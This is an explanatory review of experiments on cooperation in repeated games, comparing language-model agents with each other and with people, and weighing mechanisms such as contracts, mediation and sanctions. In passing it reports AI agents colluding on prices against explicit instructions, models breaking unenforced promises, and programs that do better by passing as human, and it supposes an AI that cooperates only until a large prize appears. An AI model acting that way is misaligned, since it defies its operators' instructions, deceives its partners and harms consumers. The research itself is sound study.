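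Language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT, make this problem more pressing because they don't need long training in a particular market. Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer (2024) let copies of GPT-4, a 2023 model, set prices in a simulated market. The copies soon charged more than the competitive price, and small changes in the wording of their instructions changed how much more they charged. Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin's *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) cites an August 2026 study by Anthropic in which Claude agents colluded on prices, and notes that agents have colluded against explicit instructions.

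### Language models in the repeated prisoner's dilemma

In *Playing Repeated Games with Large Language Models*, Elif Akata and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 play ten-round games against other models and simple programs. GPT-4 did well in the prisoner's dilemma, possibly by repeating strategies from the thousands of pages about the game that were probably in its training data. But it was very unforgiving. If a partner defected once and then cooperated in every later round, GPT-4 kept defecting to the end. It became more forgiving when the researchers told it that the other player could make mistakes.

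In theory, cooperation should depend on the chance of another round as well as on reciprocity. Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) tested this in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, using tournaments with the forest payoffs. Language models played against ten standard strategies, including tit for tat and grim trigger, and successful players gained copies from one phase to the next. The table shows how often two of the models cooperated.

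| Chance that the game ends after a round | δ | Gemini 2.5 Flash (2025) | GPT-4o mini (2024) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 0.90 | 85% | 88% |
| 25% | 0.75 | 77% | 87% |
| 75% | 0.25 | 2% | 96% |

Honest trade cannot last at a δ of 0.25, so Gemini was right to stop cooperating. It grew from 2 of the 24 players to 16, while GPT-4o mini was eliminated by the third of that tournament's five phases. GPT-4o mini probably hardly responded to the change in game length, although Payne and Alloui-Cros describe it as doing the exact opposite of Gemini. When three games in four end after one round, about three quarters of all moves are opening moves, compared with about a tenth in the long games. A player that always opens by cooperating and sometimes retaliates will therefore appear more cooperative in short games without changing its strategy.

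The models' written reasons often mentioned the chance of the game ending, but this does not show that they calculated with it. In one game with a 25% chance of ending after each round, Gemini's explanation gave this chance as a reason to prioritise short-term points. Yet at a δ of 0.75, grim trigger is worth trying even if only one partner in five also plays it. In another tournament, Claude 3 Haiku, a 2024 model, was the most likely to resume cooperation after a partner had cheated it. Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament only once, and all of these models were small or already old.

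Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, asked each model 50 times what it would do in the first round and after each possible outcome of the previous round. This is more informative than watching games unfold. They used the forest payoffs but neutral labels for the actions, and at first told the models only that the game would last several rounds. The table shows how often each model chose to cooperate.

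| Model | First round | After mutual cooperation | After being cheated | After cheating | After mutual defection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (2025) | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | 82% | 100% | 0% | 2% | 42% |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5 (2025) | 100% | 100% | 0% | 54% | 100% |
| Llama 3.3 70B (2024) | 100% | 100% | 26% | 98% | 56% |

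Only Llama ever let a defection go unpunished. Claude and GPT-5 punished it, then offered to cooperate again after a round of mutual defection. That offer seems a sensible way to end a feud, but it leaves them open to exploitation. Suppose Ben leaves an empty bag every month. Claude's rule is to leave a full bag first, an empty one after being cheated, and a full one again after both have left empty bags. Ben therefore gets 5, 1, 5, 1 and so on. If he is perfectly patient, this averages 3, the same as honest trade. If he discounts the future at all, always cheating is better for him than honest trade. At a δ of 0.5, he averages 3.67 and Claude 0.33.

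Pal and colleagues then told the models that the game would end after each round with a probability of 1%, 10%, 20% or 50%. Claude and Llama did not change their play in response. As the chance of ending rose, Gemini cooperated less in the first round and after mutual cooperation, and GPT-5 became less forgiving. GPT-4o's choices varied without a clear pattern. Gemini and GPT-5 responded sensibly, but neither played a Nash equilibrium strategy at any of the four settings. Llama played one at all four without adjusting to the chance of ending, because it always chose grim trigger, which is an equilibrium whenever δ is at least one half.

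Most of the models showed the same weakness when they knew which round was last. In games of exactly ten rounds, four of the five cooperated throughout, although defecting in the last round gives a higher payoff whatever the partner does. Only GPT-5 defected in that round. People did better in Dal Bó's four-round games, where they rarely cooperated at the end.

The models' apparent goodwill also depended on the wording of the prompt. When it included "Maximize your own number of points", Claude, Gemini and GPT-4o switched to defecting almost always, while Llama played grim trigger. Their reward in the original prompt was already their total number of points, so the added sentence did not change the game, but it seems to have changed what kind of player the models inferred they should imitate. A user who bluntly asks a model to maximize their own result in a long relationship could easily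 get a worse one.

### Can reasoning models learn an equilibrium?

A model that starts badly might still improve as it learns about its partner. Kang (2026) proved in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* that certain agents, without special training, will eventually play close to a Nash equilibrium of the remaining repeated game. Each agent has beliefs about its partner's strategy. It draws one strategy at random according to those beliefs, plays a best reply to it, and updates its beliefs as it sees more moves.

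An agent that responds to a single guess makes mistakes, but Kang shows that when payoffs run from 0 to 1, the expected loss is at most the chance that two independent guesses would differ. If Ada assigns 90% probability to one strategy and 10% to another, that chance is 1 − 0.81 − 0.01 = 0.18. The loss disappears as she becomes certain. She doesn't need to identify the strategy exactly, as long as the remaining candidates give her the same payoffs for every plan she might now follow.

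The proof rests on demanding assumptions:

- The agents see every action perfectly. In the basic version they also know all the payoffs, though Kang extends the result to agents who must learn their own from noisy experience.
- Each agent considers a finite list of strategies, and the partner's real strategy is on it.
- Play eventually rules out every strategy on the list that would call for a different plan.
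- The game is not one of a class, like stone, paper, scissors, in which learning and best replies conflict.

The second assumption is the hardest to accept because the partner is also learning, so its real strategy includes how it learns. Garrido-Merchán's monograph covers results showing that no learning rule that uses only a player's own payoffs can reach a Nash equilibrium in every game. Kang avoids these results by assuming that the partner's real strategy is among the possibilities from the start.

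Agents must also plan more than one round ahead to sustain honest trade. Akata and colleagues had improved GPT-4's play in some games by asking it to predict the partner's next move before choosing its own. Kang proves that such agents will reach an equilibrium of the stage game, so in the forest trade both sides would leave empty bags. Simulations with Qwen3.5-27B, a 2026 model, were consistent with this result. In these simulations, the model picked a likely partner strategy from a menu, and a program then did much of the planning by trying out possible replies. Even where the theorem holds, the agents may settle on permanent mutual defection.

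### Four mechanisms compared

If models often miss cooperative equilibria, changing the rules they play under may help. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested four such changes with the same games and six players. The players were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Qwen3-30B, GPT-4o, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without step-by-step reasoning. GPT-4o dates from May 2024 and the other models from 2025. Every prompt told the model to maximise its own points. The models made more than 50,000 decisions in total.

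They played a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 3, 2, 1 and 0, and a three-player public goods game. In a trust game, one player decided whether to invest and the other whether to share the return. In the traveller's dilemma, two players each named a price from 2 to 5. Both received the lower price, but the player who named it gained 2 more and the other lost 2, so each had an incentive to name a price just below the other's.

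Tewolde and colleagues compared these mechanisms:

- Repetition kept the same partners together with a δ of 0.8 and showed them the last three rounds.
- Reputation gave each player new partners every round, with a record of those partners' recent games. A fuller version also showed what their earlier partners had done.
- Mediation let players hand their decision to a mediator whose rule everyone knew. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, the mediator could cooperate if both players delegated and defect if only one did.
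- Contracts let players agree on payments that depended on their actions. If a defector had to pay 2 to a cooperator, cheating would earn 1 instead of 3 and cooperation would be dominant.

For mediation and contracts, each player proposed a version, the players voted, and the winning version applied. The table shows the share of the possible gain that the players achieved, where 0% means everyone defected and 100% means everyone cooperated.

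| Mechanism | All models equally common | After selection for high payoffs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Repetition | 59% | 99% |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 32% | not tested |
| Reputation, fuller record | 23% | not tested |
| Mediation | 70% | 100% |
| Contracts | 80% | nearly 100% |

In theory, none of the mechanisms had an advantage. Tewolde and colleagues proved that if some outcome is better for everyone than a one-shot equilibrium, mediation and contracts can each support it in a subgame perfect equilibrium. Repetition and the fuller version of reputation can too if δ is high enough, and the 0.8 used in these games was well above the level needed. But always defecting was still an equilibrium under every mechanism.

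Tewolde suggests in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* that some mechanisms are easier to understand. A contract states the new incentives explicitly, while a reputation has to be interpreted. The ranking also follows how much a player must guess about others. A good contract makes cooperation the best choice whatever the other player does. Under repetition, a player must guess one partner's strategy, and under reputation, it must guess how a whole population will interpret its record. The models' reasoning fits this explanation, since they mentioned uncertainty about the others in 58% of their decisions under reputation, far more than under any other mechanism.

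The fuller record seems to have confused the models, though it should have helped, because in theory a record must show whether a defection was cheating or justified punishment. They even cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no record yet. Nobody had given them a shared rule for good and bad standing, so a system that provided one might do much better. Tewolde stresses that the experiment compared particular versions of the mechanisms and cannot rank the mechanisms in general.

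Changing δ to 0.7 or 0.9 made little difference to cooperation under repetition in the prisoner's dilemma. Honest play is an equilibrium at both values, so this is not a clear failure, though people usually cooperate more as the future gets longer. Under reputation, the models cooperated more when δ was lower, the opposite of what theory predicts.

The last column of the table comes from a calculation in which models that earned more than average became more common over 1,000 steps. Without a mechanism, GPT-4o was the only model that still cooperated often. The others exploited it so heavily that it earned less than it would have if everyone had defected, and selection therefore removed it. With a mechanism, a model that defected faced retaliation, or lost a payment or the mediator's cooperation. Models that could sustain cooperation earned more with each other, so they spread, and cooperating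 earned them even more as the other models became rarer.

Selection in this calculation changed how common each model was but not how any model behaved. The calculation also started from a population in which many players already cooperated under the mechanisms. With far more defectors at the start, the population might have ended in universal defection.

Contracts and mediation also had the advantage that the software always collected the payments and followed the mediators' rules. Repetition was the only mechanism in which partners had to enforce cooperation entirely by themselves. Given that, 59% among a mixed group of models is a respectable result.

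### Contracts that agents write themselves

Agents with a real task have to work out what a contract should cover, which is harder than choosing payments for a small game. Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026), in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, had two copies of the same model cross a board of red and blue squares. Each square required a chip of the same colour, and one player had red chips and the other had blue. They could promise to use their chips for each other's later moves, but nothing enforced these promises.

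The six models broke their promises to pay 32% of the time on average, ranging from 1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94% for Qwen3-30B. The other four were GPT-4.1, two versions of Llama 4 and Qwen3-235B, and all six dated from 2025.

In another version, the players could first negotiate a contract. When a judge model turned the agreement into code that transferred the chips automatically, the players' joint reward rose from 77% to 89% of the maximum. On boards where each player needed the other's chips, both reached the goal 61% of the time without a contract, 79% with a coded contract and only 46% with one in ordinary language.

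The written contracts covered about as many squares as the coded ones, so their terms were not obviously worse. Both kinds usually covered fewer squares than the players needed, so the players had to arrange the remaining moves as they went along. With written contracts, they proposed about half as many of these extra deals. When they refused one, they nearly always said that they already had a contract. An incomplete agreement can therefore do harm if it stops the parties from cooperating on what it leaves out.

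In experiments by Wyse and colleagues, coded contracts raised the weaker player's reward by 68% on boards where one player could finish alone, and left the stronger player's reward about the same. The stronger player could have demanded more but rarely did. The experiments used single games in which software enforced the contracts, so they could not test whether agents would honour a contract to protect a continuing relationship.

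### Punishing agents or blocking them

In laboratory experiments, people gradually moved to groups whose members could punish free riders. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, David Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues (2025) gave language models a similar choice. Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 series (2024) often avoided the group with sanctions and contributed little, while some models without reasoning joined it and cooperated. Reasoning may not be the main cause, because in *CoopEval* the newer models defected in one-shot games whether or not they used reasoning.

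In a game of repeated giving that Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes ran in 2024, populations of Claude 3.5 Sonnet used costly punishment to reach higher scores, but GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash did not benefit from it. Hyland-Wood and colleagues also describe a July 2026 experiment with a market of 18 agents, in which a mediator that guaranteed both sides of each trade did better than costly sanctions or a court with a public record.

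Hyland-Wood and colleagues compared punishment with prevention in a simulated town. Ten agents could work, talk, vote and commit four crimes: punching, intimidation, theft and arson. All ten ran on Grok 4.20, a 2026 model, but had different written personalities. In some runs, the software blocked every criminal action. In others, agents could report a crime, and the software punished the offender if the report was proven.

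Blocking necessarily worked every time, because a refused action never happened. Sanctions did not stop the main offender, an agent called Anchor whose personality instructions were to create conflict, including physical confrontations. In the study where reporting was easiest, Anchor committed 86% of the crimes and received 54 of the 57 sanctions. The median time between a sanction and the same agent's next crime was one hour of game time. The study compared two kinds of proof.

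| | Witness reports | Signed record of every action |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Crimes | 154 | 118 |
| Reports | 50 | 39 |
| Reports proven | 21 | 36 |
| Crimes by agents other than Anchor | 28 | 11 |

The other agents committed fewer crimes in runs with better proof. However, the prompt in those runs also told them that every reported crime would be proven, so the announcement itself may have deterred them. Reporting was also risky, because offenders often attacked the agents who reported them.

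The failure to deter Anchor is weaker evidence against sanctions than it appears. An offender gained 80 points of influence from an intimidation and lost 210 if a report of it was proven. Agents reported about a third of crimes, so even if every report had been proven, the expected penalty would have been only about 69 points. Agents would have had to report more than 38% of crimes for offending to lose influence on average. An ordinary agent that cared only about its own influence might also have kept offending, and Anchor had a further reason in its instructions.

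The results are also hard to generalise because the study used one model and had one dominant offender, with three to five runs for each condition. Two of the three researchers designed the record system they tested, and all three designed the blocking rules, although they registered their plans in advance and published every run. They did not test attacks on the system or measure how much useful activity blocking might prevent. Agents could still mislead or insult each other through permitted actions.

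In the final study, the agents belonged to three organisations, and one of them ran the town's only record. While that organisation was honest, its record prevented crime as effectively as a shared record that every organisation checked for itself. When it cheated, it let its own agents commit 71 crimes, rejected all 42 complaints about them and upheld all 55 of its false accusations against others. Under the shared record, the same attempts at cheating produced no crimes and no false convictions.

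The agents did nothing effective about the dishonest host. Agents from the other two organisations filed 3 complaints on the first day and 24 on the second, even though none had succeeded, and nobody proposed removing an agent of the organisation that cheated. In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, officials enforce the rules because the community stops cooperating if they don't. These agents kept taking their complaints to the same host, so it didn't have that reason to be honest.

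## Experiments in which people play with machines

Suppose Ada learns that Ben has handed his side of the forest trade to a program. The payoffs and the discount factor haven't changed, so honest trade is still an equilibrium whenever δ is at least one half. But Ada will trade honestly only if she expects the program to do the same and would rather keep the trade going than cheat. She might trust the program less than she trusted Ben, or trust it just as much but feel less bad about cheating it.

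### Trusted and exploited

In *Algorithm exploitation* (2021), Karpus, Krüger and colleagues separated these two possibilities using one-shot games played for money. Their participants, recruited online in the United States, knew whether they faced a person or an AI. The AI cooperated as often as people had in the same role.

In their trust game, the first player can stop, leaving both with 30 points, or let the second player choose either 70 points each or 100 for the second player and none for the first. The table shows how often people cooperated in this game and two others.

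| | With a person | With an AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trust game, first player | 74% | 78% |
| Trust game, second player | 75% | 34% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 49% | 36% |
| Stag hunt | 86% | 80% |

Mistrust does not explain the gap. Among second players, 79% expected a human partner to trust them and 83% expected an AI to, and they chose only after seeing that the partner had trusted them. Among people who expected their partner to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, 71% cooperated with a human and 54% with an AI.

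People exploited the AI when they gained by it, and a wish to beat the machine does not explain this either. In the stag hunt, a player who defects on a cooperator finishes ahead of the partner but earns fewer points than by cooperating. The small difference in that game between play with AI and with human partners could easily be chance. In a further game, people reported feeling much less guilty about exploiting a kind AI than a kind person.

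How people treat AI players seems to depend on culture. For *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025) repeated two of the games with 600 people in Japan. In the trust game, 56% of second players there repaid an AI's trust and 66% repaid a person's, a gap that was not statistically significant. In the prisoner's dilemma, participants cooperated with AIs and with people at almost identical rates. Japanese participants who had exploited an AI rated their guilt at 2.5 on a scale from 0 to 6, while Americans rated theirs at 0.7.

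Guilt matters less in a repeated game. Suppose cheating an honest partner makes Ada feel bad enough to cancel 1 of the 5 units she gains. Her temptation payoff is then 4, and grim trigger keeps her honest at any δ above 1/3. With a program she feels no guilt, so the threshold is back at 1/2. If δ is 0.4, she will trade honestly with Ben but cheat his program. If δ is 0.8, self-interest is enough to keep her honest with both. Only conscience restrains people in one-shot games, so these games probably exaggerate how much a machine partner changes behavior in a long relationship.

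### Hidden and disclosed machines

*Cooperating with machines* (Crandall, Oudah and colleagues, 2018) compared 25 algorithms across many two-player repeated games. The best algorithm quickly learned to cooperate with copies of itself. When it was paired with people who did not know they were playing a program, the two sides cooperated in fewer than 30% of rounds, though pairs of people also did poorly.

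The team then let the program exchange messages with its partner. The program already chose from a set of strategies, including trigger strategies that reward a fair deal and punish departures from it. The new version, called S#, announced what its current strategy would do next and considered the partner's proposals when choosing its next strategy. Both players picked their messages from a fixed list. In the final study, 66 volunteers played three games, including a prisoner's dilemma. Messages doubled the rate of mutual cooperation, both between two people and between a person and S#, and the two kinds of pair cooperated about equally often.

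S# sent more threats and less praise than people did. Two S# programs playing each other did better than two people or a person paired with S#, because S# usually did what it said it would and rarely abandoned cooperation once it was established. Crandall and colleagues estimated that pairs of people would have done nearly as well if they had done the same. But S# often fails to establish cooperation with people when it cannot send messages, according to *Confronting barriers to human-robot cooperation*, a later study of the same program.

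The interface hid who the partner was, so this experiment could not show how people would treat a partner they knew was a program. Karpus and colleagues cite a 2019 experiment by Fatimah Ishowo-Oloko and others in which cooperation collapsed as soon as people knew they were playing with a machine. Designers therefore face an awkward choice, because a program that passes as human may get better results for everyone by deceiving its partners.

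Language models may have made the choice less stark. In *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2026) had 1,152 Chinese students play ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma, with a new partner and a short exchange of messages each round. Some played with people and others with GPT-4 agents that had one of three personas. Cooperative agents sought the best joint result, selfish agents sought the best result for themselves, and fair agents weighed both but favored themselves slightly.

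When participants knew whether their partner was a person or a machine, they cooperated with fair agents about as often as other participants did with people. They cooperated less with both the selfish agents and the cooperative ones, which almost always kept their promises. The main results were the same when participants knew only that a partner might be a person or a machine.

The fair agents sometimes broke a promise to cooperate. Wang and colleagues suggest that this helped because people respect a partner who is willing to stop cooperating when others don't return it. It may have, but the fair agents also wrote different messages and reached more agreements than the others, so the broken promises may not have been the cause. Participants also had a new partner every round, so they could not punish an agent that had cheated them or earn its future cooperation.

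### One conversation is enough

In *Playing Against the Machine*, Anwar and Georgalos (2026) studied repeated play between people and a machine they knew was a machine. In the paper's October 2026 version, 234 people each played seven matches of a repeated prisoner's dilemma, with an 80% chance of another round after each one. Most played against GPT-5.2, a model from December 2025, which started each match with no memory of earlier ones.

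The payoffs were T = 37, R = 30, P = 17 and S = 0, so grim trigger can sustain cooperation if δ is at least 0.35. The actual δ was 0.8, well above that threshold. Cooperation was also fairly safe to try, since grim trigger does as well as always defecting, or better, if at least 27% of partners play it. The table shows how often people cooperated.

| Partner and chat | All matches | Last three matches |
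| --- | --- | --- |
| AI, no chat | 49% | 55% |
| AI, chat before each match | 84% | 84% |
| AI, chat before every round | 85% | 83% |
| Person, chat before every round | 76% | 80% |

A single conversation raised cooperation with the AI by 35 percentage points, and further conversations added almost nothing. With chat before every round, people's cooperation rate was 8 points higher with the AI than with each other, but this difference was not quite statistically significant and shrank to 3 points in the last three matches.

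The AI opened nearly every match by cooperating, so people who defected without chat were often exploiting a cooperative partner. Anwar and Georgalos regard this as consistent with the exploitation that Karpus and colleagues found. But they had no group of people playing each other without chat, and 49% is not obviously low. Without chat, 58% of people began a match with the AI by cooperating. The figure was 61% for people playing each other in a treatment of Dal Bó and Fréchette's 2011 experiment where, as in the AI game, grim trigger did better than always defecting only if more than 27% of partners used it. The games differed in other ways, but the comparison does not suggest that people cooperated less because their partner was a machine.

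Defecting was also a poor way to exploit the AI if it defected in response. When δ is 0.8, always cooperating with a tit-for-tat player earns 150 points, while always defecting earns 105. People who defected may not have known that the AI would retaliate.

When the AI could chat with people before a match, 96% of its contributions contained a threat to punish defection, and about half spelled out tit for tat. People talking to each other made promises but no threats, and only 3% of their contributions stated any rule for later rounds. In matches between people, cooperation followed 85% of contributions that promised it and 78% of those that didn't.

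Nobody tested a chat in which the AI made no threats, so it is unclear whether the threats produced the cooperation. A friendly agreement to cooperate might have worked just as well, as it does between people.

### Why the March version disagreed

In an earlier version of the study, from March 2026, Anwar and Georgalos reached nearly the opposite conclusion, writing that people cooperate with AI but "don't trust it the way they trust other humans". Cooperation with the AI levelled off at about 82%, while pairs of people reached 94% with one chat per match and 99% with a chat before every round.

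The results for the AI hardly changed between the two versions, but the human comparison did. The March version had only 126 participants, all of whom played with the AI, and its figures for pairs of people came from Dvorak and Fehrler's earlier experiment in Konstanz. For the October version, Anwar and Georgalos added their own pairs of people, who chatted before every round, and a group that played the AI without chat. The new pairs cooperated only 80% of the time in the last three matches, compared with 99% in Konstanz. Both groups had human partners, so something else must explain the difference, such as who took part or how the sessions ran.

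The two games were also less alike than the March version assumed. In Konstanz, random errors could change a player's action. This made cooperation riskier, with a required share of 40% instead of 27%. The added risk should have lowered cooperation there, so it cannot explain why the Konstanz pairs did better.

The findings about strategies also reversed. In the March version, the most common strategy after one chat with the AI was grim trigger, while most people who chatted with a human partner before every round cooperated unconditionally. In the October version, with chat before every round, people tended towards tit for tat with a human partner and unconditional cooperation with the AI. The October comparison of cooperation rates deserves more weight because both groups took part in the same experiment. The estimates of strategies are uncertain in both versions.

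### Threats that nobody tests

The strategy estimates are uncertain partly because the AI rarely defected first, so many people never had to decide whether to punish it. Some who seemed to cooperate unconditionally might have retaliated at once if the AI had defected. People defected on each other more often, so they had more chances to show that their cooperation was conditional, which could explain at least part of the difference between the two groups.

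Anwar and Georgalos also report that players carried out their threats to punish only about half the time. The figure comes from the sessions with chat before every round and combines the messages of both sides. It provides almost no evidence about people, because the AI made about 544 of the 558 contributions that contained threats. The player who made the threat defected in half of the 108 cases in which the partner had defected in the previous round. Some of these threats may have been warnings about the next defection, in which case a player who cooperated once more was still keeping to the threat.

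A threat carried out half the time can still deter cheating if the temptation is small. With this experiment's payoffs, someone who always defects against a partner who punishes half the time earns 37 in the first round and an average of 27 in each later one. At a δ of 0.8 this is worth 145, slightly less than the 150 from steady cooperation. The same threat would not deter cheating in the forest trade, where a persistent cheat would earn 5 at first and an average of 3 from then on, which beats honest trade at any δ below 1.

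A threat can work without being carried out, but only if the machine predicts that people would retaliate, and these experiments provide little evidence that they would. People may also stop checking on a partner that has never cheated them, much as soybean breeders did not notice that sanctions were weakening in fertilised fields. After years with reliable machines, people might not notice that they had stopped checking until a new version behaved differently.

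### Partners with nothing at stake

In most of these experiments, only the person had anything to gain or lose by keeping an agreement. The AI in Karpus and colleagues' games copied human cooperation rates, and GPT-5.2 cooperated because of its training and instructions. Such experiments can show how people respond to a machine that behaves in a certain way, but not whether the prospect of human retaliation would restrain a machine with strong preferences about the outcome.

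S# comes closer, because it was built to earn points. In simulations, it learned to exploit partners that gave in, and to settle for fair cooperation with those that resisted. Its cooperation therefore depended partly on what its partner would tolerate, as the theory predicts, but these were small games played for points.

The stakes for people were low too. In the first sessions with GPT-5.2, participants earned about £15 on average, including £5 for turning up. A match lasted five rounds on average, far too few to distinguish a machine that values the relationship from one that is waiting for a better opportunity. An AI that would break an agreement for a prize worth thousands of ordinary rounds could cooperate throughout. An operator could also change an AI's conduct between matches, as Pal and colleagues did by adding one sentence to a prompt.

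Researchers could at least test people's threat to punish a machine. They could make an AI partner defect at a chosen moment after a long spell of cooperation, as Calvano and colleagues did with pricing programs, and see whether people punish it, how soon they forgive it, and whether they would treat a person the same way. If the AI's winnings went to a real person or organisation, punishment would also reduce what that recipient gets, although the loss might still not matter to the AI itself.
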